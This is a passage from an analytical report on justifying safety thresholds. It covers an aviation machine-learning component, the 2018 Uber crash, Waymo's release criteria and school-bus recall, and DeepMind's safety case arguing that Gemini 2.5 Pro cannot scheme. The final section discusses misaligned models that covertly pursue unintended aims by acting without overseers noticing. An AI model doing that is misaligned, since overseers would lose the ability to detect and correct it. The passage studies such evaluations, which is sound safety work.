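| 6 | 12.4% | 5 | 150 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 54 | 5 |

The shared budget is 20 per 100,000, and none of the three thresholds keeps both missed signs and false alerts within it. With these figures, the team would need a better network or a reason to treat a false alert as less serious than a missed sign. One such reason may well be that a crew can look up and see that there is no sign. But if the system braked automatically, as the full version can, a false detection could stop an aircraft in front of another.

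Pai also leaves robustness for later work. He thinks failures on unusual inputs, such as distorted images, mostly result from describing the operational design domain too narrowly, and proposes that they share the 12.4% allowance with ordinary errors. If half the allowance went to unusual images, the limit for ordinary ones would fall to 6.2%, below the 10% he specifies.

His definition of a hit requires a correct bounding box as well as a correct label, but he does not specify how much overlap makes a box correct or at what confidence score the network reports a sign. Nobody checks the boxes in operation, so the component would count some reports towards its six that testers would have scored as misses.

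### Where the aviation guidance stands

Pai wrote the paper because guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did not explain how to derive a requirement on a learned component from a safety objective. The guidance he cites is the second issue of an EASA concept paper, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications (NPA 2025-07, November 2025) and a third issue of the concept paper (dated 3 June 2026), both listed in EASA (2026). NPA 2025-07 responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, which apply to aviation only through the sector's own rules.

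None of this is binding yet. Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, how the evidence is linked to the safety assessment. Pai's chain of reasoning from the severity class to the miss rate would be a good answer if it came with results from real sequences.

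The industry standard is also late. SAE International's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have been working on it together since 2019, and it is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the draft, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

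The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled data and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. An autonomous version of the sign classifier, at level A or B, would fall outside it. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". They also state that a deployed model is software, and that software is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model stays within its permitted error rate. If so, the reasons for that rate matter a great deal.

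Pai says that parts of his work have already informed the two committees. A worked calculation like his would naturally belong in their collection of use cases, which was due in the second quarter of 2026. EUROCAE now gives the due date as 30 June 2027.

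## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: design limits explained only afterwards

Pai published the reasons for his limits before anyone had built the component, whereas Uber's reasons for its braking rules became public only after one of its test cars had killed a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had developed the driving system and employed the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency but was streaming a television show on her phone.

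The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019). The agency's public case file includes its *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the software, and its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, which covers how Uber ran its tests.

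### From first detection to impact

Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along a lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

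| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
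| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The operator takes the wheel |

The sensors tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds, but the software discarded the evidence of her sideways movement each time it reclassified her. The NTSB writes in one place that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. In another, it writes that the software could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks but would not assign them the goal of crossing. The second account fits better with Uber's later correction, which added crossing as a possible goal.

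Uber knew that people jaywalked. It trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. One part of the company therefore treated jaywalking as an ordinary hazard, while the software that predicted pedestrians' paths had no goal for jaywalkers. A recorded link from the hazard to the path-prediction requirements could have exposed the mismatch.

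### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when this second began.

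Uber told investigators that it had added action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report what caused those collisions or whether Uber considered them when it chose the delay, but such evidence might have supported the delay.

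A full rationale would also need the rate of false emergencies, the share of those that cleared up within a second, and how often an operator would fail to brake in time. The NTSB's reports contain none of these figures and give no reason for choosing one second instead of half a second.

Some press accounts gave ride comfort as the reason instead. Streetsblog Los Angeles' *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) relayed a journalist's view that cautious software brakes more often and makes rides less comfortable. The NTSB does not list comfort among Uber's reasons, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017.

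After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in steps, testing the effect each time, and then removed it. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at speeds of up to 25 mph. This doesn't prove that the delay was unnecessary at 45 mph, especially as Uber had also changed other parts of the system. But a similar test before the crash would have provided some evidence for or against the original one-second delay.

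### Collisions the car could not avoid

At the end of the second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits would now avoid the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

In practice, the car would rarely have braked hard. A situation counted as an emergency only if braking within the limits could not prevent the collision. A second later, a car travelling at 45 mph would be 20 m closer, so braking within the limits could then be enough only if the hazard had moved or the software had reassessed it. If a real pedestrian stayed in the way, the rules prevented hard braking altogether. This matches what Uber told investigators soon after the crash. According to the preliminary NTSB report, as quoted by Streetsblog Los Angeles, Uber did not enable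 emergency braking under computer control, "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

The NTSB gives no separate reason for this rule or for the values 7 and 5. The worry about false alarms could explain why Uber wanted limits at all, but not why it chose these values. Police found in tests that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road.

The jerk limit may have mattered more in this crash than the one-second delay. At 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 seconds to build up to a deceleration of 7 m/s², but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have reduced the speed at which the car hit Herzberg only from 39 mph to about 35. Also raising the jerk limit to the 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later would have reduced it to about 23 mph. The calculation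 ignores brake lag and the slight slowing already under way. An engineer who justified each number separately could easily have missed the jerk limit's effect, because it depends on how the numbers combine.

### Switching off the Volvo's brakes

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber's design switched them off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module could not prioritise between commands from the two systems.

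These reasons explain why the systems could not run together as they were, but not why it was acceptable to test without the Volvo's systems. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for braking. NTSB does not report whether Uber had considered these changes before the crash, or what they would have cost. Under the British ALARP test, Uber would have had to explain why it had not made them earlier.

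Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its systems switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, even with no response from the driver. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. According to the NTSB, the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian only at speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling at about that speed or slightly faster when the Volvo's brakes would have engaged. The system could slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which is hard to reconcile with impacts below 10 mph. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

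### The operator as the last safeguard

All these decisions left more for the operator to do. She had to notice hazards that the software had misjudged, brake during the one second when it would not, and take over when it could not prevent a collision within its limits. She also had to do the job of the Volvo's emergency brakes. In the crash, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to respond.

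Until autumn 2017, a second employee had sat in the passenger seat to monitor the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, explaining that a new tablet had made recording events simpler and that using one operator per car let it test more cars. The tablet was a reason to think that one person could manage the recording, but it could not replace a second person watching the car's path. The driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use it.

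The SMIRK team likewise counted on a driver to make up for missed pedestrians, but SMIRK's driver is already steering and watching the road, while Uber's operator had spent 19 minutes supervising a car that drove itself. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when failures are rare. Uber's operators would therefore probably have become a less reliable safeguard as its software improved.

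Before the crash, Uber had evidence that its operators' attention was a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The cameras in its cars could have shown how common this was, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible offence. In Tempe, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put her phone.

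An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB calculates that she could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. This estimate looks cautious, because the car left the bend 74 m from the point of impact and needed about 22 m to stop, which would have left her roughly 2.6 seconds to react. Relying on the operator could therefore have worked here, but only if she was watching, and Uber had done little to check that its operators were.

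### What Uber had on file before the crash

None of the three NTSB reports cites a document from before the crash that weighed the risk of suppressing braking, limiting it, switching off the Volvo's systems, or relying on a single operator. Such documents may have existed. NTSB notes that ATG had a technical System Safety team, whose engineers may have analysed some of these decisions. But ATG had no formal safety plan, no operational safety division and no dedicated safety manager, so it is unclear who would have compared the software team's assumptions with what operators did on the road.

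The NTSB's investigation established the car's design limits and, for some of them, the reasons Uber gave afterwards. It cannot show that better documentation would have saved Herzberg's life. An engineer could have written "the operator will brake" next to the one-second delay, and a manager could have signed it. Uber already had a written ban on using phones, and the operator ignored it. A written rationale would have helped only if someone had tested its claim that operators were attentive, found it weak, and changed the design or the supervision.

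### Findings, changes and a safety case framework

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

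Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The car now braked hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and the software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Two employees rode in each car, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the employee in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also created a safety department and placed its operational safety team there, separate from development and testing.

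When Uber replayed the crash data through software from September 2018, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The result suggests that the changes worked together in this case. But Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

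In November 2018, Uber also submitted a voluntary safety self-assessment to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Uber later published a safety case framework, a general outline for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles. A framework can show where a braking limit belongs in the argument, but the reason for the limit's value has to come from the completed safety case and its evidence.

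The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them. It wanted Arizona to require developers to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. None of these recommendations would explicitly require developers to justify individual thresholds, although a good reviewer who read that the operator was the main safeguard might have asked how Uber knew that operators were paying attention.

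Regulators can also give developers a bad reason for choosing a threshold. California makes companies report how often their driving systems disengage and hand control back to the operator. The NTSB notes the criticism that a company could improve its figures by making its system slower to disengage, which might increase risk. A reviewer who saw fewer disengagements would need the rationale for the new threshold to tell whether the system had become safer or was only slower to hand back control.

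NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system covering safety policy, risk management, checks on whether safeguards work, and training and communication. Uber expected this to take until 2024. NTSB closed the recommendation in April 2024, after another developer had acquired ATG, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

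## Waymo: acceptance criteria for releasing a driverless system

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs taxis in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Uber relied on an employee in that seat to catch its software's mistakes, but Waymo must decide before each software release whether the car is safe enough on its own. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

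Two papers by Waymo staff describe how the company decides whether to release a driverless system. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria the company uses to approve a release. "Absence of unreasonable risk" is the industry's definition of safety. Under the standard ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so somebody still has to decide how much risk society accepts.

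### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it judges the result against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Causes of hazards, by probability and worst plausible harm | A risk target for each cause; completion of the analyses |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | A risk matrix; serious weaknesses need mitigation or escalation |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests | Explicit pass conditions; a risk assessment of any requirement that has not passed |
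| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start | A reference model of behaviour, with a minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | An adjusted rate for human drivers |
| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars, slow driving | Target rates |
| 7. Rules of the road | Obedience to traffic law in tests and on the road | Minimum scores; target rates for selected rules |
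| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context, judged qualitatively |
| 9. High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury | Coverage and performance; the rate at which new situations turn up |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, at their worst plausible severity | A suitable resolution for every bug in scope |
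| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Review and deadlines for every risk above "very low" |
| 12. Field safety | New risks that appear in service | Case-by-case action, up to suspending the service |

Several of these criteria concern the work Waymo's staff have done rather than how the car drives. For example, a release could satisfy much of the third criterion by passing every test attached to its requirements, but this is reassuring only if the requirements are good.

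The table contains no numbers because Favarò and colleagues publish none. They say that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for examples of how the company sets targets. In the ninth criterion, they write the cut-off for how common a situation must be as "X%".

### How Waymo approves a release

Each criterion has an owner, an expert who recommends its target and reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, the top tier, approves the targets before the evaluation and approves the release afterward.

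The board makes a qualitative judgement, in which no criterion formally outranks another, because it has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one figure, which seems right, since there is no obvious common unit for an open software bug and a collision rate. They add that a single failing indicator seldom establishes that a risk is unreasonable, though single events have blocked releases in the past.

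In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target would delay approval. The two accounts are compatible if a missed target leads to a discussion after which the board can still approve the release. The most useful record for a reviewer would then be the minutes of that discussion, showing which target the release missed and why the board accepted it. Neither paper includes an example of such a record.

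The board also decides how to deploy a release. It can rule out driving in dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where the system is less proven. A mileage cap limits the total harm from an unknown fault, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a person crossing in front of the car. The cap is therefore a good reason to try a release whose performance is uncertain, but not to accept a fault that Waymo already knows about.

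### Where the reasons go

In its safety case, Waymo must argue that each acceptance criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. The first argument includes the justification for the target, whereas AMLAS has no separate file for that justification.

The team that writes the safety case sets out these arguments in tables with columns for the context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. In the counter-arguments column, the team must name alternatives and explain why Waymo rejected them, much as a British duty-holder does under ALARP. Favarò and colleagues say Waymo added the last two columns to combat confirmation bias, the tendency to collect only favourable evidence. For the same reason, Waymo gives the writing to a team that did not develop the methods described. The owners of the methods check the text, and another internal reviewer looks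 for bias.

This is a better template than the development log SMIRK's team used, which omitted the confidence settings they rejected. But only the template is public. Favarò and colleagues describe their work as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and neither paper includes a completed table for a target.

### Two criteria in more detail

Waymo has published most about collision avoidance testing. The benchmark is a model of a driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is sober and always watching the danger, which makes it a stricter standard than an average that includes drunk and distracted people. In each group of scenarios, the car must at least match the model both in avoiding collisions and in limiting injuries.

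According to the published material, the test covers only conflicts that other road users start and only a system in full working order. It also gives weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Favarò and colleagues leave out the minimum scores, which vary between groups.

Those scores matter because Waymo grades groups of scenarios as a whole. In an invented example, a group has 100 scenarios, and the car does better than the model in 15, worse in 5 and equally well in 80. The car does better overall, but all five of the worse results could be collisions that an attentive driver would have avoided, so a reviewer would want to know what those five have in common.

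The fifth criterion, predicted collision risk, compares Waymo's estimated collision rate with real human crash rates. Waymo estimates its own rate from real and simulated collisions and near misses, and adjusts the human rate to make the comparison fair. The reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference, whether the release is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter. Neither paper gives the size of the difference or the level of confidence that Waymo requires.

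Real driving alone could not show how often a release would have the worst crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless system does no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, which would take almost three years at two million miles a week. The release that later caused Waymo's trouble with school buses was in use for about 11 weeks before the company began replacing it, or at most 22 million miles at that rate. The prediction for any one release must therefore rely on simulation and on data from earlier software, and its rationale should explain why both still apply. Favarò and colleagues concede that high confidence from real outcomes will take years.

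### Human drivers or fixed limits

Waymo compares crashes with human performance but sets its own target rates for obstructing traffic and breaking traffic rules. People already live with the risk of human driving, which helps justify using it as a benchmark. A fixed limit of, say, one serious crash per ten million miles would need another justification.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that data on human drivers are little help in deciding how often a computer may fail, because people have no equivalent fault. The comparison with humans also depends on which drivers Waymo chooses, since a car that matches the average driver could still be much worse than a careful driver.

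Philip Koopman, the contributor to UL 4600, and William Widen raise a more basic objection in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023). They argue that a low overall crash rate is not enough, because it can hide negligent driving or risk shifted onto vulnerable people. For example, a fleet could halve total deaths while killing more pedestrians.

Favarò and colleagues cite that paper and reply that a developer needs to consider both overall rates and conduct in single events. Their list includes separate criteria for traffic rules, vulnerable road users and severe crashes, which answers the complaint that Waymo looks only at totals. The list doesn't cover what the Safety Board does when overall rates are good but conduct in single events is bad, and Koopman's objection is strongest in that case.

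### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed the policies for writing claims, finding evidence and managing the case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors used a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. Waymo says the programme follows all of the guide and satisfies the standard.

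Such an audit could reveal that nobody fills in the counter-arguments column, but it need not establish whether a target is strict enough or whether a particular release met it. Waymo doesn't claim that this audit did. The announcement gives outsiders the company's account of the outcome and an approving quotation from a TÜV SÜD director, but no list of findings, exceptions or recommendations. Waymo did not publish the auditors' report with the announcement.

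TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, which lets a car request information about an unusual scene from a person at another location. The audit included a site visit of several days. Waymo stresses that the car doesn't rely solely on the answers and stays in control throughout.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers must generally stop because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month after seeing a media report.

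Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August, Waymo released a change to how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on with the stop arm still out. Like Uber's delay before braking, the feature addressed a real problem but made the car do the wrong thing, in this case when children were at risk.

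Two of the twelve criteria conflict here. The one on impeded progress includes delays to other vehicles, while the one on traffic rules favours waiting. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritising progress over traffic rules near a school bus. The published criteria show that Waymo assesses both, but not which it would put first. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo sets target rates for "prioritized compliance behaviors", but not whether stopping for school buses is one of them. Waymo may have tested the August release with school buses and missed the fault, or it may have seen a few violations and judged them tolerable, but the public record doesn't show which.

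The choice of rate could also have affected the judgement. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 police citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet would have driven about 14 million miles in that time, which gives less than one citation per million miles. No car hit anybody, so the observed collision rate would not have changed. But a car seldom meets a stopped school bus. If the fleet had met 1,000 of them and illegally passed 30 (invented figures), it would have broken the law in 3% of encounters. The same 30 violations would be about two per million miles, which sounds far less serious. Favarò and colleagues allow Waymo to measure compliance either per mile or per encounter, and the reason for choosing one belongs in the rationale.

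Waymo's monitoring found the problem. On 22 September it recorded what the company later identified as the first case, and engineers traced the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee approved a fix, which reached the last cars on 17 November. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

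The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children travel to and from school. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, then asked the company whether it would do so. Waymo declined because it believed its software fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo has not published an analysis comparing the fix with a pause of a few hours on school days, although the pause was an obvious alternative and Waymo should have explained why it rejected it.

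### How often people pass school buses

Before deciding on a recall on 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall report omits both the rates and the weight the board gave them. Human drivers set a low standard here. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, relayed reports of thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by people. But people drive far more miles there than Waymo does, so the totals alone don't show which is safer.

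Koopman rejects the comparison itself. "Waymo is making an explicit choice to gamble with children's lives," he wrote in his newsletter, as quoted by The Verge Today. The public evidence doesn't show that the August release was an explicit choice, since nobody outside Waymo knows whether anyone there had considered the fault beforehand. The word "explicit" better describes the later decision to keep driving at school times.

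A remote assistant's error exposed a different weakness on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to the assistant, in Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved. The NTSB is still investigating the cause.

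The November software fix dealt with cars that moved to avoid blocking a bus, so it may not have helped when a person gave the car a wrong answer. The criterion on traffic rules might not have covered such an error either, because Favarò and colleagues apply it only to the car's driving behaviour and treat remote assistance as part of operations. A complete argument would have to address the question the car sends, how often assistants answer it wrongly, and what the car does when its camera data conflicts with the answer.

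Violations continued after the recall, and Austin had documented 23 by late January (Education Week, 2026). Later in 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

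### What regulators can demand

NHTSA asked for much of what the papers leave out. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to describe when a car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped bus, and to give the reasons for each relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked for the values of the metrics Waymo used to assess safety and the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered. A company that fails to answer risks fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, but its answers need not be made public. In a separate inquiry, about a car that hit a child near a school in California, the public copy of Waymo's reply has blanks in place of the explanations of how the company identifies school zones and why its approach varies.

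Favarò and colleagues recall that in 2021, when its cars were already on the road, Waymo proposed that American regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which governments took up for adoption in 2026, gives outsiders a larger role by having an approval authority or its technical service assess both the manufacturer's safety case and an audit of its safety management. An earlier UN proposal that Favarò and colleagues describe would also have auditors consider whether a developer's simulations are credible, which would matter greatly for Waymo's collision predictions.

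Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A developer in Britain therefore could not defend passing a school bus by pointing to the five other vehicles that did the same. But the Act leaves it to regulations to specify what evidence a developer must supply and much of the detail of its assessment. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

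## Frontier AI models: Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

Unlike Waymo, which has published only the outline of its safety case, Google DeepMind has published an actual argument, though for a general-purpose AI model. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Six outsiders later spent three months looking for faults in the argument and published their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026).

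### Two abilities, one of them missing

Phuong and colleagues assumed a misaligned model, one with aims its developers would reject, instead of trying to prove that the model's aims were good. They argued that such a model would need two abilities to do severe harm, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness covers what a model knows about itself and its surroundings, and how well it uses that knowledge.

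| Claim | Support that DeepMind offered |
|---|---|
| A misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | Expert consensus |
| It also needs the stealth of the most skilled people, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else | Threat modelling and examples |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that much stealth | Five tests, with human results for comparison |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks basic situational awareness | Eleven tests |

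If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind therefore claimed only that at least one was missing, although it tested for both. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven situational awareness tests.

Barrett and colleagues object to this either-or step. A user's instructions might already contain the information a model would otherwise have to work out, so a stealthy model with no awareness of its own could still be dangerous. They want DeepMind to argue that the model lacks both abilities.

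Requiring the model to lack both stealth and awareness would remove the need to assume that harm requires both, but it would lower the confidence that the same tests can justify. As an invented example, suppose the tests justify 80% confidence that stealth is missing and 80% that awareness is missing, and that the two sets of tests go wrong independently. The confidence that at least one is missing is then 96%, but the confidence that both are missing is only 64%. DeepMind's version gets the higher figure because it needs only one to be missing, but it depends on the premise that harm requires both, which is the least supported part of the argument.

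### How the review worked

The reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each worked about one day a week, for a total of about four person-months. DeepMind clarified what its main claim meant before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents.

They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the six, had developed with John Rushby. It builds on the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation. The method requires a safety case to justify each step from one claim to the next and explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A reviewer therefore looks for such doubts, called defeaters.

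Each member of the team first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then checked the scope of the main claim, modelled the system, and worked out ways it could cause harm. Two members took one branch of the argument each, tested every step, and criticised each other's work. Others weighed the test results and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case had not justified its conclusion. Throughout, the team set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the developer's natural bias towards believing it was safe.

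Many of the later findings were among the doubts the six reviewers wrote down on first reading, and more experienced reviewers spotted more. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case quickly and asked DeepMind for the missing material. Instead, they spent some of the four person-months trying to reconstruct it by guessing at things DeepMind's staff could probably have explained in an afternoon.

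Some of their complaints concern form, such as missing side claims. These matter where a reason is missing too.

### How much harm is severe?

DeepMind's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but Phuong and colleagues do not define severe harm. In another 2025 paper, DeepMind researchers describe it as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leave the exact threshold to society.

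This has some merit, because a company should not decide alone how much harm everyone else must accept. But society has not agreed on a figure, and a reviewer cannot test a claim about severe harm without one. Barrett and colleagues think DeepMind should at least have stated the scale of harm it had in mind. They based their own definition on New York's RAISE Act (a law on advanced AI) and a British government risk scale. Under this definition, an incident is severe if it costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties.

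OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets the level far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure is at least 200 times the reviewers' figure. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. This reason supports a high bar, but it would equally support one ten times higher or lower.

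DeepMind also gives no reason for leaving out lesser harms, and no maximum acceptable probability for severe ones. Its wording is inconsistent, with "almost certainly incapable" in the summary and "could not" in the diagram of the argument. Pai could calculate how many test images he needed because he started from a risk target. Without one, nobody can calculate how many tests of an AI model are enough, or tell whether eleven is too few.

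Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a model will scheme, but DeepMind could still have stated how confident it was and how confident it thought it needed to be before letting staff use the model.

### Which system, where, and for how long

Phuong and colleagues wrote about "internal deployment", which means use by the company's own staff. They did not say whether the company was DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and a large cloud computing business. They also did not say what the model would be allowed to do or who would check its work.

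Barrett and colleagues had to draw up their own model of the system, with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles instructions and stores memories, the tools the language model can use, and the monitors and logs. DeepMind's tests cover only the language model. Results for one component can poorly predict how the whole system performs, as happened with SMIRK's pedestrian detector once the team added the anomaly detector.

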